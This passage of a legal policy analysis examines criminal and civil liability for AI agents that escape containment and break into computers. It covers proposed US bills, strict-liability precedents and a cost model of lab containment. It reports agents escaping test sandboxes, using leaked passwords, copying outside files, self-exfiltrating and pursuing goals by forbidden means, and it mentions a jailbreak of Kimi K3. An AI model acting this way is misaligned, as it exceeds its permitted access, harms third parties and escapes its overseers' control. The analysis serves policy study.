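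Attaching the recklessness to the human makes more sense. The offense would then cover someone who knowingly runs an agent and consciously disregards a substantial, unjustifiable risk that it will break into a computer. This matches Hawley's phrase "reckless deployment". The courts likewise judged Marjorie Knoller by her own awareness of the danger her dogs posed.

A judge might feel unable to choose the sensible reading, though, because federal courts often extend "knowingly" to the elements that follow it, and the rule of lenity favors the defendant if the text is ambiguous. Congress could avoid the problem by punishing anyone who "knowingly operates an AI agent and is reckless as to whether it will access a computer without authorization".

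### Is intentional access still required?

The bill also needs a definition of hacking. If hacking means an offense under the current CFAA, someone must have intended the access, and an agent can't supply that intent. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a Cornell Policy Review article about attackers who hide commands in text that agents read, reaches this conclusion about the basic access offense. The operator of an escaped agent would then have a complete defense, however reckless he was, because no hacking under that definition would have occurred.

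The operator test would work only if hacking meant just the act of entering without permission. Prosecutors would then need to prove recklessness about the entry, rather than the intent they can't prove in the Hugging Face case. The bill's sponsors presumably want this result, but Hawley also said in the announcement that the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. That goal is much less ambitious, because the CFAA already covers people who intend a break-in and use an agent as a tool.

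The words "damage or loss" would help prosecutors too, because almost every break-in causes a loss, even if the agent only copied files.

### The developer test

A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. "Knew or should have known" applies to the agent's ability to hack, not the likelihood of a break-in. Labs measure that ability and publish the scores, so a frontier lab could hardly deny knowing about it. The only real dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable.

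The test has one clear advantage over the present law, because it would create a duty to contain an agent, which the CFAA lacks.

It is less clear how serious the lapse must be. "Should have known" and "reasonable" are the language of an ordinary negligence suit, whereas the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. If Congress doesn't write "gross" into the statute, judges may not add it. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld Edward Hanousek's conviction under the Clean Water Act, holding that the statute required only ordinary negligence. Hanousek, a railroad supervisor in Alaska, was off duty at home when a contractor's backhoe hit an oil pipeline beside the track. Workers had earlier protected one stretch of the pipeline, but nobody protected the rest after he took charge of the project. He received a six-month prison sentence.

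In the 2026 break-ins, the labs were both developers and operators, so a prosecutor could charge them under either test and would usually choose negligence, which is easier to prove. The recklessness standard would therefore give the labs little protection. It would matter mainly for their customers, unless Congress attached a heavier sentence to the operator offense.

The developer test also does not seem to require that the agent acted on its own. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the senators about an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. The attacker is plainly guilty under existing law, and under the bill the model's developer could be guilty too if its safeguards were unreasonably weak.

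### Enforcement and penalties

According to 葉, the bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general act against operators and developers, including those who conspire or attempt to commit CFAA offenses. State enforcement would be the bigger change. Congress has often allowed state officials to bring civil suits under federal statutes, but letting them prosecute federal crimes would be extraordinary, so the provision probably refers to civil suits. Those would still help someone like California's attorney general, who had to sue OpenAI for public nuisance and misleading the public. Covering attempts would add little against a careless lab, because attempting a crime generally requires intent.

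The developer test closely resembles the negligent-design claims that section 1030(g) bars in private suits. Unless the bill removes that bar, an attorney general might be able to sue a careless developer when a company harmed by that developer could not.

The accounts mention criminal and civil liability but don't give prison terms or fines. In the title of his release, also carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promises to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time", and he has said that executives may go to jail. A company can't go to prison, so the threat applies only if "developer" includes individuals or the bill makes executives liable separately.

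The CFAA's existing penalties suggest an upper limit on the sentence for negligent developers. Someone who deliberately breaks into a computer and accidentally causes damage faces at most one year in prison for a first offense. A careless developer is less culpable, so a higher maximum would be hard to justify.

### Three examples

Suppose a lab turns off an agent's safeguards to measure how well it can hack. The agent escapes its sandbox and copies files from a stranger's server. If the manager who approved the test knew that similar agents had escaped before and that this sandbox was connected to the internet, a jury could find the lab reckless as an operator. Under the other reading of the operator test, the lab would probably be innocent, because the manager was not certain that the agent would escape.

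The lab is a developer and knew the agent could hack, so its liability depends on what it used in place of the missing safeguards. A sealed machine and live monitoring might be enough, even if the agent escaped.

Now suppose the lab believes its test machine is offline, but someone has misconfigured it. Like Anthropic, the lab may well be negligent but is probably not reckless. Whether it has committed a crime under the developer test could depend on the word "gross".

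This example also shows a flaw in dividing liability by role. The lab made its mistake in running the agent, not in building it. The operator test doesn't cover that mistake because it requires recklessness, and the developer test doesn't cover it either if "safeguards" means only features of the agent. A contractor that set up the machine may be neither a developer nor an operator.

In the third example, a restaurant supplier buys an agent to compare wholesalers' prices. One wholesaler keeps its prices behind a login, and the agent finds a leaked password online and uses it. The supplier had no idea the agent would do this, so the supplier isn't reckless. The developer could be liable if it sold an agent that was able to hack and had no safeguards against using other people's passwords.

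The result changes if the wholesaler complains and the supplier keeps the agent running because the prices are useful. The supplier then knows about the unauthorized access and may intend it, so the current CFAA could already apply. The supplier would also risk liability if it had ignored the developer's warning and disabled a setting that limited the agent to approved sites. In that case, the developer would have a good defense. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports signs in federal guidance that companies will be expected to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. A customer who never checked the agent's activity could therefore struggle to defend a civil suit, but failing to check is not reckless unless the customer had seen a reason to.

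The supplier may not be the operator if the agent runs on the developer's servers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's agent, which ran in a browser on the shoppers' own computers, does not settle who the operator is in that case. The bill needs to define "operator" clearly, because the definition determines whether a careless company is held to a recklessness or a negligence standard.

### The case for treating developers more strictly

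Developers usually know much more than their customers about what an agent can do. They can test it for weeks before release, and one improvement protects everyone its copies might otherwise harm. The restaurant supplier, by contrast, has seen only a sales demonstration. A negligence offense for operators could also criminalize ordinary people whose assistants access the wrong account, and the Ninth Circuit was already worried about turning shoppers into criminals.

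This argument works well for shoppers and small businesses but less well for a bank that runs thousands of agents on its own network. The bank decides which passwords the agents can use and which sites they can reach, and the developer may never learn either. Applying the stricter standard to whoever controlled the missing precaution would be fairer. This would complicate the law, but it would also cover the lab with the misconfigured test machine.

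### Should negligence be a crime?

The main argument for a negligence offense is that agents can do criminal things when the people behind them are at most careless. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* gives the example of an AI agent that misleads other traders by spoofing on a large scale because it wrongly concludes that spoofing is lawful. A human trader who knowingly did this would commit a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years. The people behind the agent were at worst negligent, which is not enough under the statute. The same gap in liability exists when escaped agents break into computers.

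Civil law handles most carelessness, so a gap in the criminal law is not necessarily a mistake. But victims of a computer break-in may recover little in a negligence suit if their losses are purely financial, which makes the threat of a suit weaker than usual. The federal offense of negligently letting a prisoner escape, which carries up to a year in prison, is a precedent for criminal liability. Like the officer guarding the prisoner, a lab that tests a hacking agent has chosen to take charge of something that may try to escape.

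The strongest objection is that prison is too harsh a punishment for someone who didn't realize he was doing anything dangerous. An engineer who forgets to check a network setting has made a mistake that competent people often make, and the damage depends largely on luck. If thousands of other engineers made the same mistake but their agents never left their own networks, nobody would call them criminals. In 1986 the Senate wanted to protect people who accessed someone else's files by accident, and a negligence offense would make some accidental access a crime again.

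Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, says that large technology companies should pay for the damage their agents do and that liability will make them take safety more seriously. Murphy, another sponsor, says that hacking is a crime and that the responsible companies and executives must face punishment. Hawley's argument is a good reason to make companies pay, but it doesn't show that ordinary carelessness deserves prison. Fining companies for gross negligence and reserving prison for people who saw the risk and ignored it would be easier to defend. Congress could address the gap in civil law more directly by letting victims recover their financial losses.

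### What "reasonable safeguards" would mean

A criminal statute must give people fair notice of what it prohibits, and AI developers have few settled practices to guide them, but the bill would probably survive a challenge on this ground. The Supreme Court held in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that a criminal law can require people to judge a matter of degree correctly, and juries routinely decide whether a driver took reasonable care. But drivers have had a century of traffic rules and verdicts to guide them. A lab can be fairly sure that it should check whether an "offline" machine is actually offline, but much less sure how many layers of isolation a jury would expect around a new model.

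Published standards would help. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a September House proposal to create security standards for companies. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also discussing whether to require AI companies to demonstrate "reasonable precautions". The commitments that executives signed at the White House include "layers of controls and audits", and a prosecutor could quote those commitments against a lab that signed them but skipped the controls and audits.

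Standards can also be too lenient if the labs write them. Hawley complained at the hearing that AI executives say they would welcome regulation but "want to write all the regulations". Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tug owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. But that was a civil case, and it would be much harder to defend sending an engineer to prison for doing what engineers at every other lab did.

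### Open-weight models and security research

The developer test is especially awkward for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or shut the model down. If courts decide that removable safeguards are reasonable, these developers will have to do little to meet the test. If not, releasing a capable open-weight model could become a crime in practice, although Congress never voted to ban it.

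More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and other subjects. The United States would have trouble prosecuting Moonshot, so the bill would mostly restrain American developers. Hawley says he is targeting large technology companies, but the summary of the developer test includes no exemption for small open-weight projects. Congress should decide openly whether to restrict open-weight releases instead of leaving the decision to juries.

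Security researchers have a similar problem, because they deliberately build agents that can hack. A researcher who publishes a tool for finding weaknesses in one's own network knows that others could use it to attack someone else's. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that broad and ambiguous hacking laws such as the CFAA discourage good-faith research. He was discussing a different bill, which would have raised the CFAA's penalties, but a vague negligence offense would make his concern more serious.

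The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith research wouldn't fully protect researchers, because it doesn't necessarily cover people who publish a tool that others misuse, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general. Researchers would need an exemption in the statute itself, and Congress would have to write it so that a lab couldn't avoid liability for an escaped agent by labeling every test as research.

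### Amending a technology-neutral law

The doubt Leonard Bailey expressed to Johnson about amending a technology-neutral law applies to this bill because the bill singles out AI agents. If Robert Morris released his worm today, a court might have to decide whether a program that guesses passwords and picks its own targets is an AI agent. Two companies could make the same careless mistake with equally destructive software, and only the one whose software used a language model would face the new offense. Companies would also have a reason to dispute whether their products count as AI agents.

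Congress could adopt a neutral recklessness rule, like its 1994 offense of recklessly transmitting harmful code. The new offense could cover anyone who knowingly runs software while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will enter other people's computers. An ordinary user who clicks on the wrong link would not be guilty, because he hasn't consciously taken such a risk.

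A neutral negligence offense would be far more dangerous, because it could make criminals of hobbyists whose scripts request the wrong page and small companies that misconfigure a backup program. If Congress wants to punish negligence at all, it has a good reason to limit the offense to developers who know their agents can hack, even if that leads to some arguments about definitions. Bailey's objection is therefore more persuasive against the bill's operator provisions, where a neutral rule would achieve the same result.

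## Liability without fault: from United States v. Park to the 2026 proposals

The Hawley–Murphy bill requires proof of at least negligence for everyone it covers. But Liu reports that at his September hearing, Hawley described a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that is strict liability, because even a careful person who breaks something has to pay. Several other proposals would make a lab liable for its agents' actions however careful it had been. American criminal law has long treated people who sell food and drugs in much this way. The best-known case, United States v. Park, involved rats in a food company's warehouse.

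### Rats in a Baltimore warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating some of the food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park. Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial.

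Park testified that he had asked the company's legal vice president about the Baltimore letter and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. He didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. But he conceded that his responsibilities included sanitation, and that largely the same people handled it in both cities. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

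In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction by six votes to three. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor must show that an executive's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation, and that he failed to do so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it.

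An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that food law requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible". Courts have read this defense narrowly. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit denied it to a Hawaiian food company whose rice attracted birds. The company had ordered materials for a wire cage, which arrived late, but the court found that it could have thought of a cage sooner.

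It is debatable whether this is liability without fault. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that the majority had described negligence and that the trial judge should have explained this to the jury. After the Philadelphia letter, a jury could easily have found Park negligent. The question matters more when a judge imposes prison, which the statute allows for up to a year on a first offense. Two executives of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although they said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. A divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, and the lead opinion described the men as having negligently failed to prevent the outbreak.

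### The presumption of a guilty mind

For most crimes, the Supreme Court starts from the assumption that a conviction requires fault. Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector, was hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he found heaps of rusting practice-bomb casings. He sold about three tons of them for a profit of $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider this, reasoning that he had clearly meant to take them.

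The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1952. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that courts should presume that an offense like theft requires a guilty mind, even if Congress doesn't mention one. He distinguished theft from "public welfare offenses" such as selling bad food. Those offenses usually carry small penalties and do little harm to the defendant's reputation, and the defendant could normally have prevented them with reasonable care.

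The Court has since extended the presumption well beyond theft. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned an unregistered rifle that counted as a machine gun because it could fire automatically, but he said it had never done so in his hands. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew what the rifle could do, partly because many Americans innocently own guns and the maximum sentence was ten years. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife and others on Facebook. The Court held that negligence was not enough to convict him of making threats, and it reversed his conviction because the jury had needed to find only that a reasonable person would see the posts as threatening.

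These cases interpret statutes, so Congress can still create a strict-liability crime if it does so clearly. Section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code would generally confine strict liability to "violations", which aren't crimes and can be punished with a fine but not prison. If a statute outside the Code imposes strict liability for a more serious offense, a conviction on that basis is reduced to a violation. A prosecutor who wants the heavier penalty must prove at least negligence. This rule would allow Park's $250 fine but require proof of fault for the DeCosters' prison terms.

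### Whether hacking is more like bad food or theft

Computer intrusion under the CFAA is much closer to theft than to the regulatory offense in United States v. Park. The Senate Judiciary Committee called it trespass, prison terms can run to several years, and few employers would overlook a hacking conviction. Ordinary people also access other people's computers all day, nearly always with permission. A strict-liability version of the access offense could criminalize anyone whose software followed a bad link, and it would be hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Morissette v. United States and Staples v. United States.

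Failure to contain an agent is a better candidate for strict liability. A company that holds food for sale knows that its mistakes can hurt strangers who can't inspect its warehouse. A lab that switches off an agent's safeguards and tells it to hack is in the same position. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a person could be guilty of possessing unregistered hand grenades without knowing that they were unregistered, because nobody is surprised to learn that the law regulates grenades. An agent running without safeguards is more like a grenade in this respect, while a shopping assistant is more like the rifle in Staples. If Congress wants a strict-liability crime at all, it should punish the failure to contain an agent running without safeguards, and only with fines.

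It would then matter much less who restarted OpenAI's tests on July 7. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *Park*, a prosecutor could charge whoever had the authority to stop the tests, without proving what anyone knew. The doctrine doesn't help prosecutors today because it requires an underlying violation, and a CFAA violation requires intentional access.

An executive at a lab would also find it harder than Park did to claim that he was powerless. Nobody at Acme put the rats in the warehouse, but a lab chooses to run the test. Even if the agent escapes through an unknown flaw, a prosecutor can argue that the executive could have used a machine with no internet connection or delayed the test. If courts always accepted that argument, the defense would be meaningless. But Acme had inspectors who wrote to tell it what was wrong and came back to check whether it had fixed the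 problem. Those letters make Park's conviction seem much fairer, and labs will get no such warnings unless the government also creates an inspectorate.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Civil law accepts liability without fault more readily than criminal law does, and the usual starting point is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner in Lancashire hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old shafts underneath it and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay. American courts developed this into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities. The standard example is blasting with dynamite, where the person who blasts must pay for the damage even if he took every precaution.

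The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

1. There is a high degree of risk.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not in common usage.
5. It is inappropriate for the place where the defendant carries it on.
6. The danger outweighs its value to the community.

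The third *Restatement* reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage.

Hacking tests clearly meet the requirement about common usage, since few organizations run such agents without safeguards. The requirement about care is harder to meet. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a tank car at a rail yard near Chicago and cost almost $1 million to clean up. He reasoned that ordinary care can stop a tank car from leaking, and that negligence claims deal well enough with people who don't take that care. A lab could make the same argument, because checking the internet connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's intrusions and a sealed machine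 might have prevented OpenAI's. The case for strict liability is therefore weaker when the missing precaution is more obvious, since the victim can sue for negligence instead.

Strict liability would make the most difference to a lab that isolated its machines and monitored every run but still lost control of its agent. If that happened several times at careful labs, a plaintiff would have good evidence that care can't eliminate the risk. None of the 2026 break-ins provides such evidence yet.

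The requirement of physical harm is the larger obstacle for a company like Hugging Face. The third *Restatement* defines physical harm as bodily injury or damage to land or tangible property, and copying four code repositories causes neither. An agent that made people ill by shutting down a water plant would cause physical harm.

The law on animals is a more promising analogy. A tiger's owner must usually pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage had an excellent lock, because liability for wild animals is strict. The owner doesn't have to leave the cage unlocked, as in Jack Nelson's comparison. A separate strict rule covers cattle that break through a fence and trample a neighbor's crops. Cattle aren't vicious, and keeping them is respectable, but they wander, and the farmer profits from them. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI agents, but it would have to extend an old rule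 to software, and this rule too covers only physical harm.

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, does this for developing, training and releasing frontier models. Its findings state that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that for computer break-ins, but a legislature may reasonably decide to act without waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence.

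### What existing law offers

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the surest way to make AI safe is to hold its creators "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want to rely on existing laws, which mostly require the victim to prove negligence or a defect, although Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define who must pay for what a rogue agent does or how careful a developer has to be. On October 9 a new White House task force issued a press statement telling AI companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, but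 the statement doesn't create a duty that a victim can enforce.

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable under existing law when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The warning is roughly right about criminal law but overstates the gap in civil law, where a careless lab may well be liable, at least for physical damage. If the lab was careful, or the damage was purely financial, the victim may get no compensation.

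Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson thought that the Federal Trade Commission could instead treat break-ins by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice can be unfair without bad intent if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. But the commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, and the victim of a break-in is often another business rather than a consumer.

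### The proposals

Paul Ohm asked Congress for strict liability, though accounts of its scope differ. Liu reports that he proposed it for cases in which an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. LaCasse says the rule would cover developers and deployers in cases of serious physical injury or death, and doesn't mention infrastructure. Roll Call reports only that he wanted strict liability for AI developers. The rule would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

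Ohm suggested amending the CFAA to let people sue developers and deployers for damages and losses when an agent commits a less serious cyberattack. The CFAA already allows private suits, so his amendment would be useful only if it removed the need to prove intentional access. It would also have to deal with the Act's current bar on negligent design claims.

The Institute for Law & AI made a similar recommendation three years before the break-ins. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators, Arnold (2023) asked Congress to make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He had in mind criminals who misuse a model. His separate recommendation of strict liability for harm from a model's own "agentic" behavior, such as copying itself out of the lab or pursuing goals it has set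 for itself, fits the 2026 incidents better. OpenAI might reply that its agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal it gave them, which was to solve the test. Arnold would probably reject this argument, since he wants to discourage any behavior that lets models act without human oversight.

Of these papers, only *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability in criminal law. It considers agents that hire people through online labor platforms. Suppose an agent pays a courier to plug a device into a company's front-desk computer so that the agent can get into the network. The courier thinks he is delivering a spare part. Under existing law, he is probably innocent because he doesn't know he is helping the agent break in, and the agent can't be guilty.

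Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks" and would require intent for the offense of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict-liability offenses for public harm and systemic risks, along with corporate governance duties. Despite its name, the strict liability rule for users and workers is close to negligence, because if everyone knows that plugging a stranger's device into an office computer is dangerous, a courier who does it should have known too. It would still be harsh to convict him without asking whether he had any reason, in his position, to think of the danger. Pearson (2026) would instead give people who merely use AI a "negligence shield", because the models are so complex and unpredictable.

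Two recent drafts in Congress focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which is full strict liability. Whether a victim like Hugging Face could recover damages would then depend almost entirely on the definition of "harm."

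The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. The word "unintended" means a victim wouldn't have to prove intent, but it leaves open whether a careful developer would have a defense.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, has four grounds for liability, only one of which is strict, though the bill is often grouped with the strict-liability proposals. Two of the grounds, bad design and inadequate warnings, require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The third applies when a product doesn't live up to an express promise. Under the fourth, which is strict, a developer is liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably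 dangerous" to people even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

The bill's strict liability provision would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The defect must exist "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never meant to release its research model. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version it sold had the safeguards that it removed for the test. The design claim has the same problem. Although the bill counts testing as part of design, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. The bill was written with chatbots that harm customers in mind, and its findings mention teenagers who died.

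The bill also appears to leave companies without a right to sue. It defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, which would get around the rule against recovering purely economic loss, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the enforcement section gives the right to sue to federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and does not list companies. Hugging Face might therefore have to persuade an attorney general to act. A U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a title with nearly identical headings, so it could have the same gap.

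The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets out its limits most explicitly. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a figure the draft leaves in brackets for each state to settle. They would pay only for catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, property damage above $1 billion within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can't argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously. The bill exempts deployers, users and suppliers of evaluation tools, so Irregular would probably have owed nothing under it if one of Anthropic's exercises had led to a catastrophe. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer's liability is limited to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release, which brings back part of a negligence test. The institute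 also has a companion bill that treats the developer as a product manufacturer and bases liability on whether the model was defective.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Harm covered | Fault required | Defenses and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm's testimony | Developers and deployers | Serious injury or death; also damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu | None | A separate right to sue under the CFAA for other losses |
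| Arnold | Developers and some deployers | Attacks on critical infrastructure, harm from the listed weapons, harm from self-directed behavior | None | No defense that "the model did it" |
| Krook (criminal) | Users, hired workers and developers | Common-knowledge risks; for developers, public harm and systemic risks | None, except intent for bypassing safeguards | The agent itself is not liable |
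| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | None | Reasonable care is no defense |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a product | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Lack of reasonable care for design and warnings; none for broken promises and defective products | The defect must exist at sale or distribution; a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification |
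| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | No intent; the role of reasonable care is unclear | Stronger state laws would remain in force |
| Future of Life Institute | Developers above the computing threshold | Catastrophic harm only | None | Deployers, users and universities are exempt |

Only the CLAIM Act draft, Arnold's rule on self-directed behavior and perhaps the SAFE AI Act draft seem likely to impose liability for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without proof of carelessness. The others either apply only after a disaster or were written for different kinds of accidents.

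### Objections and possible limits

Punishing someone who did nothing wrong is unfair, and that is a nearly decisive objection to criminal liability without fault. An engineer who checked everything and still lost control of an agent doesn't deserve a conviction, and neither does his chief executive.

It is much weaker against civil liability. A builder who took every precaution and still cut his neighbor's cable isn't to blame, but neither is the neighbor, and one of them has to pay to replace it. It seems fair for the builder to pay, since he chose to drill and was earning money from the job. Employers already pay for their employees' carelessness for the same reason, even when they hired and supervised them well.

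Legislators who want a criminal offense could add a due-diligence defense. Canada's Supreme Court developed one in 1978, in a case about a city charged with polluting a creek and a river through a contractor's garbage dump. For such regulatory offenses, the prosecution proves that the pollution happened, and the defendant avoids conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. This is negligence with the burden of proof reversed, although Canadian lawyers call it strict liability. The reversal would matter a great deal in a case against a lab, because the lab has the logs, the messages and the people who remember the meeting, while Hugging Face has only the evidence on its own servers. Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offense could work in the same way if the company has to prove that it took reasonable steps.

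Labs have a better objection, which is that strict liability could discourage useful testing. Other people benefit when a lab discovers that a model can break into hospitals, but the lab alone would be liable if the test went wrong. It might test less, or test only what it expected to be harmless. A rule that covered accidents in testing but not accidents after release would be especially foolish, because a lab could avoid liability by skipping the test and selling the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by covering development, training and release.

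Another option is to reward labs that cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares liability as a deterrent with immunity in exchange for audits and transparency. Arnold suggested that developers might apply for a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability if they meet set conditions, but only in connection with stolen or openly released model weights. If either idea were extended to hacking tests and a certified lab's agent wrecked a company's systems, the company would bear the loss. A legislature could instead reduce the damages a certified lab owes without eliminating them, or require the lab to pay into a fund for victims.

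A developer's liability could also be large, because an agent that gets into one widely used service can interrupt the business of thousands of companies, each with customers of its own. The AI LEAD Act, which covers financial and reputational injury, sets no cap on compensation. The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill limit how often a developer must pay, but not how much. A developer would owe nothing for $900 million in property damage, but could owe the full amount for $1.1 billion.

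Congress has capped damages before, in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, the owners of nuclear power plants buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. The total available is now more than $16 billion, and they owe nothing above that limit unless Congress decides otherwise. In return, they give up many of their legal defenses after a major accident. A similar pool for AI labs would guarantee victims some money even if the responsible lab went bankrupt. But insurers would need to estimate how often agents escape and how much damage they do, and a few months of disclosures are a poor basis for that.

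For ordinary break-ins, a narrower rule would be enough. A lab could be strictly liable to the owner of any computer its agent entered without permission, but only for the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system. The CFAA's definition of "loss" already covers these costs, so courts could use it. Hugging Face could recover its investigators' fees without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew, while customers who were only inconvenienced would still have to prove negligence. The lab could roughly predict what an escape would cost it, and because this liability would be civil, it would not send anyone to prison for an accident.

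## What each standard would lead a lab to do about containment

A lab has to decide how much to spend on containment before it knows whether an agent will escape. If its managers think only about money, they will compare the cost of each precaution with what the lab would expect to pay after a break-in, which depends on the standard of fault. The following example uses an invented lab and illustrative numbers.

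### One lab and four levels of containment

Suppose an intrusion by one of the lab's agents costs outsiders $40 million. The lab can choose among four levels of containment.

| Level | Precautions | Cost per year | Yearly risk of an intrusion | Expected harm per year | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trusts the sandbox as delivered | $0 | 20% | $8 million | $8 million |
| B | Checks for outside links before each test | $1 million | 8% | $3.2 million | $4.2 million |
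| C | Also removes every link and monitors each run live | $2.5 million | 3% | $1.2 million | $3.7 million |
| D | Also puts a second, independent barrier around every test | $5 million | 2% | $0.8 million | $5.8 million |

Level C is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. Moving from A to B costs $1 million and prevents $4.8 million of expected harm, and moving from B to C costs $1.5 million and prevents $2 million. Moving to D would cost another $2.5 million and prevent only $0.4 million. This comparison of cost and harm prevented is Learned Hand's test of reasonable care, applied to one precaution at a time.

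The next table shows the lab's own expected cost per year, in millions of dollars, assuming for now that victims always find out whose agent harmed them and that a liable lab pays damages equal to the harm.

| Standard | A | B | C | D | The lab chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | A |
| Recklessness, if the lab has seen the risk | 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | B |
| Recklessness, if the lab has never tested its containment | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | A |
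| Negligence, with due care set at C | 8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5 | C |
| Strict liability | 8 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 | C |

Under a purpose or knowledge standard, the lab is never liable, because nobody there wants a break-in and a 20% chance of one is far from practical certainty. Containment then costs money without reducing the lab's liability, so the lab buys none.

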